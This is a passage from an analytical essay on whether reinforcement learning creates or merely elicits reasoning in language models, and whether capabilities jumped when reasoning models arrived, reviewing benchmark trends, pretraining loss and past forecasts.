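In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many tries at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 tries.

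Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time, and training raises one of these rates to 90 percent but lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy on one try rises from 5 to 45 percent. With 100 tries at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's chains of thought for the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For 24 of them, the model had produced at least one valid chain. They also found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, could extend the range of problems a model solved.

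Venhoff and colleagues sorted the sentences in chains of thought into types of reasoning, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each type, they found a pattern of internal activity that would push the base model towards it. The base model then wrote the answers, while signals from the reasoning model determined when to apply each pattern.

Steering only about 5 to 12 percent of the tokens closed about 76 percent of the gap between base and reasoning model on three mathematics tests for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent for distilled models. Both the timing of the steering and the type of reasoning chosen mattered. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing the type at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent.

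The 76 percent is an average over easy and hard cases. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the method recovered only 49 to 60 percent of the gap on the two harder tests. Answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about very long reasoning. The researchers had used the reasoning model's output to find the patterns, so the base model did not supply everything.

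*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that an activation pattern taken from a base model made the reasoning model finetuned from it backtrack, but didn't have that effect on the base model itself. Apparently, the base model already had the representation, and finetuning trained the model to use it for backtracking.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. But the study also found that longer training modestly improved the model's reasoning, though teaching it to present its answers in the right format had a larger effect.

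Yang compared 20 released models with the starting models they were trained from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or being right more often after finishing. Yang also counted the problems that the starting model got wrong on all eight tries but the trained model solved, then subtracted the reverse cases. On net, these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. But all 20 were trained from models that already reasoned at length, so the study doesn't cover the original step from immediate answers to long reasoning.

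The best evidence for new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They turned Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots, into programming problems in a syntax they invented, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. A small Qwen model failed all 100 test problems in one family, with 128 tries at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because there were no successes to reinforce.

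Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Once this produced a few complete solutions, they rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly until the model could solve the whole family of problems. In other experiments with simulated bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of skills but did badly on problems that required an unconventional solution.

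Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning could widen or narrow the range of problems a model solved. After training on mathematics, a Qwen model usually did better on other mathematics problems with one try but worse with 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one try and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

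The same study compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training. The average number of different strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used these strategies, because a strategy it uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from 16 attempts about 44 percent of the time.

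Some researchers take a position between these two. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills in new ways if the model had already learned each one. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that it is less clear how far such training can teach completely new skills. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can help create abilities when combined with search, interaction or new information that changes what the model can reach.

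Part of the dispute is about what it means for a base model to be able to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The claim that a model "can" solve a problem therefore needs a limit on the number of tries, just as the claim that fast thinking "cannot" reach an answer needs a limit on practice. With a limit of about 1,000 tries, reinforcement learning on the models in these studies has mostly raised the likelihood of solutions the base model could already produce. It has added new solutions mainly where the base model almost never succeeded.

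That can still be a large practical gain. A base model that finds the right answer once in 100 tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right, while a trained model that finds it 90 times in 100 is very useful. Brown also says in his interview that a rare success is valuable when it is easy to recognise. For example, someone who stumbled on a faster sorting method would notice the speed at once.

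If training mostly turns rare successes into reliable ones, forecasters can use a base model's score after many tries as a rough ceiling for what a reasoning model built from it could achieve in one. Yue and colleagues compared these scores for six training methods, using 256 tries for the base model, and found that all six fell well short of the ceiling. This way of forecasting would have missed the Manufactoria result, because the base model scored zero there.

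### A smooth curve and a missing faculty

Within the range of the o1 charts, accuracy rose gradually with both inference compute and reinforcement learning. If slow thinking were a faculty that a model either has or lacks, accuracy should have jumped once developers switched it on. The gradual rise fits better with the view that thinking varies by degree.

Progress on a single task can be abrupt even when the average is smooth. For example, a model may have no chance of completing The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and a fair chance with 50 million. The curves are evidence against one threshold shared by all tasks, but they are compatible with a different threshold for each task.

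GPT-4 gained little from long reasoning, while o1 gained a lot because developers had increased how much each extra token improved accuracy. The o1 training chart suggests that this increase was gradual on the AIME, but the Manufactoria experiment shows that training can also produce a sudden improvement on a narrow group of problems.

As with search in Hex, a large step along a smooth curve can produce a capability jump. The size of the jump is about b log₁₀ (C₂ / C₁), where C₁ and C₂ are the old and new amounts of inference compute. With b at 19 points, Claude's thirtyfold increase in tokens gives the 28-point gain that Ord found on MATH. If the line continued, another 28 points would require 900 times the original number of tokens. On HealthBench, where b was only about 0.1 points for budgets above the usual one, a 900-fold increase would add about 0.3 points.

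## Whether capability jumped when reasoning models arrived

According to premise 5, slow thinking arrives suddenly in language models and helps on a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so forecasters can now compare more than two years of reasoning models with the earlier trend. Whether they find a jump depends partly on how they define one.

### What counts as a jump

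Suppose the best score on some test rises by b points a year until a new kind of model appears at time t₀. Afterwards, the score at time t is

y = a + bt + J + c(t − t₀).

Here a + bt is the old trend continued. J is a level shift, a one-off step up, and c is a slope change, a lasting increase in the yearly rate. If b is 10 points a year, a level shift of 10 points puts models one year ahead of the old trend and keeps them there. A slope change of 10 points a year puts them one year ahead after one year and three years ahead after three. The slope change matters more for long-range forecasts, but it takes longer to detect.

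AI Impacts, a research group, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, which here is J / b. A 30-point step equals three years of progress on a test where scores had risen by 10 points a year, and 30 years where they had risen by 1. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts looked for steps of at least ten years and found ten events of more than a hundred years. One was the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram. The ten-year threshold is demanding for AI, where ability was already rising fast. A two-year step would be small compared with nuclear weapons, but it could still leave a government with two years less to prepare than it had expected.

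### Scales that create or hide a jump

A test's scoring rule can turn steady progress into an apparent jump. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if the model gets all of them right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

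| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.6% |
| Second | 70% | 2.8% |
| Third | 80% | 10.7% |
| Fourth | 90% | 34.9% |
| Fifth | 100% | 100% |

The share of digits each model gets right rises by the same amount from one model to the next, but nearly all the improvement in whole answers comes from the last two models. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the right one, the sudden gains became gradual.

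The harsh score is still reasonable, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a wrong digit. The jump in usefulness is therefore real even if the underlying skill improved steadily. Scoring can also hide a jump. If the old model already scores 97 percent, its successor can gain at most 3 points, however much better it is.

The horizontal axis matters as much as the vertical one. Suppose accuracy rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in the tokens a model writes. A company's old model writes 1,000 tokens per answer and its new one writes 30,000. The gain is

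20 × log₁₀ 30 ≈ 30 points.

Accuracy jumps by 30 points when plotted by release date, equal to three years of earlier progress if it had been rising by 10 points a year. But both models lie on the same straight line when accuracy is plotted against the number of tokens on a logarithmic axis.

Now suppose the company had spread the same increase over three years, roughly tripling the tokens each year. Each tripling adds about 10 points and other improvements add 10 more, so accuracy rises by 20 points a year and the line on the chart gets steeper without a step. In both cases, the extra progress ends when token use stops growing. The same relation between thinking and accuracy can therefore produce either kind of jump, depending on the company's budget and release schedule. The example leaves out what training adds at a fixed answer length, which was the smaller part of the gain in Ord's comparison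 of Claude models.

### Eight curves and four measures

The most thorough test for a jump is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April of that year. It used four measures of ability:

| Measure | What it covers | First forecasts use data up to | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks on one scale | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Length of software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
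| Combined Math Index | School, competition and research mathematics | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | No sign of it |

To put mathematics tests of different difficulty on one scale, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty d and a sharpness s for each question. A model's probability of answering correctly is then

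1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d))).

With s at 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly 50 percent of the time. That rises to 73 percent for a model one unit better and 88 percent for one two units better. The ability scale doesn't stop when models get every easy question right, because harder questions can still distinguish between them. But the formula determines the size of the units, so "twice as fast" is true only on this scale.

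Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allows for both a level shift and a slope change. A third was a line that could bend, with whether and where it bent estimated from the data. The other five can curve upwards throughout. They range from one that barely accelerates, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

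A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted them to the early part of the data, measured how far they missed later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared four versions of the data. One used only record-setting models, another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a third corrected for the fact that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

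On the first three measures, progress clearly sped up relative to a single straight-line trend. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others, which is the best evidence that capability jumped.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. In this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

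Epoch AI's test is weaker evidence on whether anyone could have foreseen the jump. A line for reasoning models needs results from at least two of them, so nobody could have drawn it before o1. That curve scored well by extending the new trend once it had begun, and Epoch AI included it already knowing that reasoning models had done well. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, including a quadratic, which has no step or bend at any date. The data therefore don't rule out that progress was already accelerating and that reasoning models continued the same curve.

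### What else changed in 2024

The label "reasoning model" covers several changes. Epoch AI points out that inference compute, reinforcement learning and the writing of reasoning tokens all grew within the same few months. Only the writing of reasoning tokens closely resembles slow thinking. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's short answers, so part of the jump might have come even if models had kept answering immediately.

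The dates also don't quite match the release of o1's preview. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, five months before the preview. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, a month after it. A sudden jump in scores may explain the early date. Fitting a bent line with no gap to data that contain a jump tends to put the bend before the jump, because the steeper part has to start early to reach the higher level.

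By a rough calculation, a step of about 3 points in September would be enough to put the bend five months earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 130 in June 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, a rise of about 17 points a year. If that was 90 percent faster than before, the earlier rate was about 9 points a year. The two trend lines then separate by about 8 points a year, or about 3 points in five months. By AI Impacts' measure, 3 points is only about four months of earlier progress.

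Comparing two OpenAI models gives a larger estimate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, released 11 months later. If these are ECI scores, as seems likely from their values, the 22-point difference equals about two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate, which would put o3 about a year and a half ahead of the old trend. This estimate includes the faster progress after o1 as well as any step, and it starts from a model that Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon overtook. Both estimates are far below ten years. The slope change mattered more than the step, because an extra 8 points each year is almost as much as a full year of progress at the earlier rate.

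The change was less uniform across individual companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores rose at their old rate until late 2025, then also began to rise about twice as fast. nostalgebraist's explanation is that each company got a single boost when it scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic did so later. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, long chains of thought were not enough to speed up progress, and the timing depended on how much the company invested in training them.

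Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, from METR. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If METR is right, the second acceleration has a cause that none of the five premises covers.

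### How long a task models can finish

METR's time horizons extend the comparison to late 2026. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent, as in Greenblatt's test of immediate answers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on its own. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

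*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. By May 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy for the leading models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results that November, and METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

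A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, and one of 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10. On a logarithmic scale, the slope is now nearly twice what it was before 2024. Most of that change had happened when the doubling time fell to four months, and there is no second jump of similar size in the figures since then.

METR's choice of tasks favours premise 5. METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Written reasoning should help most with work like this, because many of its steps depend on earlier ones.

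Part of the acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so their horizons could have grown quickly then without an equal gain in ability. This can't explain why growth stayed fast once horizons had reached several hours.

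Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for them changed doubling times by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which remains untested, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the estimated doubling time could be wrong.

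### How broad the gains are

The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because their tasks can be verified. In an earlier essay on reasoning models, Epoch AI contrasted a mathematical proof, which software can check automatically, with a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where one attempt can take several minutes. Feedback is also hard to get for some digital work. Instructions for video-editing software are easy to find, but people have to judge whether an edit is good, and their feedback is expensive.

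The essay predicted that reasoning models would help beyond mathematics and code, wherever a judge can easily recognise good work, which might include legal writing and analytic philosophy. METR's November update gives some reason for doubt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can't score arguments well can't provide the readily available feedback needed to train another model to write them. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

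According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he said that a fuller understanding would need much more work. Progress on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to progress on open-ended ones. If models have improved more slowly on open-ended tasks since 2024, whatever sped up progress on checkable tasks did not help equally on all tasks, which would count against the broad version of premise 5.

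Models also do worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. In programming, METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

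*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from differences in how the companies and METR measure a task's length.

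Brown disputes the claim that reasoning models improve only where a computer can check the answer. He told Latent Space that OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes research reports, does extremely well although there is no easy way to score a report. He called this an existence proof, and a single success is enough to refute the claim. But part of his evidence was that the product was popular, which doesn't show that the models improved as fast at writing reports as they did at mathematics. Parts of a report are also easy to check, such as whether a source exists and contains the figure attributed to it.

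Most of this evidence concerns how good models are at open-ended work, while premise 5 concerns how suddenly they improved. A model can be much worse at designing tests than at programming and still have improved at both much faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends outside software, in areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, though the horizons differed greatly in length. To find out whether performance on open-ended work also jumped, researchers would need scores on the same test from several years before and after o1. Without such a series, breadth is the least well-supported part of premise 5.

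### A faster fall in pretraining loss

In 2026, progress also sped up in the part of a language model that the analogy calls fast. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69, and if the probability is always 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. The model makes each prediction in a single pass without writing any reasoning first, so loss is close to a pure measure of its fast responses.

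*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Equivalently, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose, in relative terms, by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it.

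The flat stretch in loss before 2026 supports part of the argument from slow thinking. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although their capability scores differed by 22 points. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

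The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss even if a model predicts the text equally well.

The 2026 break is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. A better base model should improve both immediate answers and every step of a longer one, so capability should also have grown faster. But according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. Three METR researchers suggest, as a possible explanation rather than a finding, that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens, and that the balance between this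 skill and pretraining has varied among OpenAI's models. If so, the gains from pretraining in 2026 may have partly replaced the gains from longer reasoning instead of adding to them.

The break may also be a delayed catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that a new model in about March 2026 combined two years of research. If so, the sevenfold acceleration exaggerates any lasting change, because progress in the years before it was unusually slow. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 and that its later acceleration was less clear, which would be consistent with Anthropic having less catching up to do. However, the two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

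On either explanation, OpenAI's models improved fastest at single-pass prediction after they had learned to reason at length. Someone who thought fast thinking was nearly complete and only slow thinking was missing would have expected the opposite order.

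## How forecasts based on the split have fared

The table lists seven forecasts that relied on the argument from slow thinking or disputed it. Four came from people who expected machines to acquire slow thinking: Bengio, Brown, Aschenbrenner and Scott Lowe, whose paper *System 2 Reasoning Capabilities Are Nigh* appeared a few weeks after the preview of o1. The three sceptical forecasts came from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, and two posts on the forum LessWrong, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* and *A Bear Case*.

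Premise 3 is that models that answer immediately have only fast thinking. Premise 4 is that written steps and search add slow thinking. Premise 5 is that slow thinking arrives suddenly and helps with many kinds of tasks.

| Forecast | Date | Claim | Premise that did the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 2019 | New networks and training methods will bring reasoning and planning | 4, with a different mechanism | Right about training, mostly wrong about networks |
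| Brown | Late 2021 | A general reasoning method is needed and will take a long time | 3, with doubts about 4 | Too slow |
| LeCun | 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" won't reason about physical interactions | None of the five | Wrong within a year, according to Aschenbrenner |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | A "System II outer loop" could be worth the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 4 and 5 | o1 followed in three months; the size is still open |
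| *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* | June 2024 | Language models may lack general reasoning, which would delay AGI | 3, with doubts about 4 | The author changed course within months |
| Lowe | October 2024 | Little remains to be done | 4 | Holds up well on verifiable tasks |
| *A Bear Case* | March 2025 | Gains won't spread far beyond easily checked tasks | Denial of 5 | Too gloomy about mathematics, unsettled elsewhere |

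### Forecasts that slow thinking would come

Bengio said that soft attention (the mechanism at the core of transformers) and deep reinforcement learning made slow thinking look feasible, and both turned out to matter. But he expected these tools to lead to new kinds of network that would have separate modules and focus on a few concepts at a time, as in conscious thought. DeepSeek instead got long reasoning from a transformer it had already built.

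Brown misjudged how hard slow thinking would be to build. In late 2021 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked him when AGI would arrive. Brown told Latent Space that he thought it was far off because nobody had a general way to make language models reason. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but suspected that it might not be so hard. By October or November 2023, results at OpenAI had convinced Brown that the method worked. The two had agreed on what was missing but disagreed on when AGI would arrive, because knowing that models lack slow thinking isn't enough to judge how hard it is to build.

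Even people who had seen the results disagreed about how much they mattered. Brown recalled a colleague who left OpenAI before o1's release, convinced that the company was overestimating its importance, but changed their mind when a rival laboratory reorganised its research in response. In Sequoia Capital's interview with o1's builders, Brown said they had believed in the general direction, but "the actual path to get here was never clear".

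Lowe argued that if the models of the day could not yet reason as people do, they would need very little further progress to do so. The prediction held up well for mathematics and programming, but it is weaker evidence of foresight because o1's preview was already out.

### Four orders of magnitude for three

Aschenbrenner's is the only one of the seven forecasts that put a size on the gain. He started from models that could use hundreds of tokens coherently and imagined them using millions, an increase of four orders of magnitude. He then borrowed the exchange rate that Jones had measured in Hex, where 1.2 orders of inference compute replaced one of training:

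4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3.

He rounded this down to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, a factor of 1,000, and compared it very roughly to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. His other figures support the comparison, since he estimated that GPT-4 used 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude more raw training compute than GPT-3 and that better algorithms added perhaps 1 to 2 more.

The weak step in Aschenbrenner's forecast is the assumed rate at which extra test-time compute substitutes for training compute. Jones varied search over only 2.7 orders of magnitude, in a game with exact rules, and Aschenbrenner himself made the claim conditional, writing "if a similar relationship held". Checking the rate on language models requires a common unit for gains from different methods.

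Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed such a unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new method:

1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the method.
2. Measure how well it performs with the method.
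3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the method would need to match the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore more than 20. Many of the estimates are lower bounds like this one, because Davidson and colleagues relied on published scores and often knew only that the improved model had beaten a particular larger model.

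Three of their methods also used more inference compute. The last column shows the gain in training compute divided by the increase in inference compute, with both measured in orders of magnitude.

| Method | Inference compute | Compute-equivalent gain | Orders of training per order of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 10 times | More than 9 | At least 0.95 |
| A checker picks the best of 100 answers | 200 times | More than 26 | At least 0.61 |
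| An agent that searches over attempts at a program | About 80 times | More than 10 | About 0.53 or more |

Aschenbrenner guessed that four orders of magnitude of extra inference compute would give a gain of three orders, a rate of 0.75. That was reasonable, because if the lower bounds in the table were the true rates and held over four orders, the gain would be between 2.1 and 3.8 orders. But none of the three methods used more than 2.3 orders of extra inference compute, and the gains from many ways of using inference compute level off.

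Early reasoning models provide a rough check. In Ord's comparison, Claude's longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the earlier model's answers, or 1.5 orders of magnitude longer. If each order of magnitude is equivalent to 0.75 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, the gain should match that from about 13 times more pretraining compute. Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models' gains were equivalent to about ten times more. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since Ho and Berg's estimates varied widely and included gains from training.

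The conversion from tokens to working time has done much worse. AISI estimated that a simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, which is 120,000 tokens at Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute. The attack required at least 30 million tokens, 250 times as many. The model may have read some of these tokens rather than written them. Even so, models have reached the millions of tokens he imagined without reliably doing the "multiple months" of work that his table matched to that many tokens.

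Progress in the length of tasks is closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast. Recent models can finish some tasks that take people about a working week, the second-to-last row of his table. But they are less reliable than that suggests. METR's stricter measure, the length of task at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, reached three hours in April 2026. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from a week to about ten weeks by the end of 2027, the year he was forecasting for.

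He also suggested that "a small amount of RL" might be enough to unlock long reasoning. That was roughly right for the first reasoning models, but by mid-2025 xAI seemed to be spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

It is harder to judge how much credit the split deserves. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, counts the one about extra inference compute as a success, even after allowing for the better information available inside AI companies. But Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, where Brown was already convinced by late 2023. He wrote that his essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. An outsider can't tell how much of the forecast came from the comparison with human thought and how much came from knowing what excited researchers.

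### What happened to the sceptics' forecasts

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* asked whether language models could reason carefully, step by step, in unfamiliar situations, which some writers call "system II thinking". If they could not, AGI would need at least one more breakthrough, and Aschenbrenner's dates would be too early. The post gave probabilities and cited models' poor performance at rearranging blocks, scheduling and ARC puzzles as grounds for doubt.

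The blocks test, in which a model must plan a series of moves to turn one arrangement of blocks into another, gave the clearest result. A disguised version replaces the usual words with unrelated ones, so remembering ordinary examples helps much less. Kambhampati's group reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that the best earlier models solved 0.8 percent of the disguised problems without a worked example and 4.3 percent with one. According to *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), a follow-up by the sceptical post's author, o1-preview solved 52.8 percent of the disguised problems and 97.8 percent of the ordinary ones.

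The author responded by raising from 65 to 80 percent the probability that current designs, with the help of tools, would eventually do original AI research. The author also raised the probability that language models would solve 85 percent of ARC problems before systems that combined them with other programs did, but only from 10 to 20 percent, which was too little. By January 2025, o3 had scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI, at about $3,000 a task, according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. That result may not have met the forecast's exact terms, which referred to the open leaderboard.

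The original evidence also had flaws. A reader quickly found many errors in the scheduling problems. The disguised blocks test used strange phrases, such as one object "feasting" another, which may have confused models for reasons unrelated to planning. So some of the earlier failures may have had little to do with a missing kind of thinking.

Kambhampati's forecast is harder to score. He and his colleagues doubted that language models would acquire System 2 competence by themselves. If o1 is a language model with more training, it is strong evidence against the forecast. If it is a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", they can say the forecast never covered it. Forecasters can avoid such disputes by stating beforehand which systems count.

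LeCun's forecast is a poor test of the split. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 could easily reason about physical interactions a year later. But GPT-4 had no special training in long reasoning, so if LeCun was wrong, slow thinking was not a major reason.

*A Bear Case* makes sceptical forecasts without using the split. Its author expected reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to work mainly where answers are easy to check, and doubted that even chains of thought with millions of tokens would solve mathematics. The author also thought FrontierMath would probably be solved by the end of 2025. That was too optimistic, since the best score was then about 40 percent, but it reached 94 percent by September 2026. The doubts about mathematics have held up poorly, but those about tasks that are hard to check are still plausible because there is little evidence on how fast models have improved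 at them.

### Forecasters who did without the split

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

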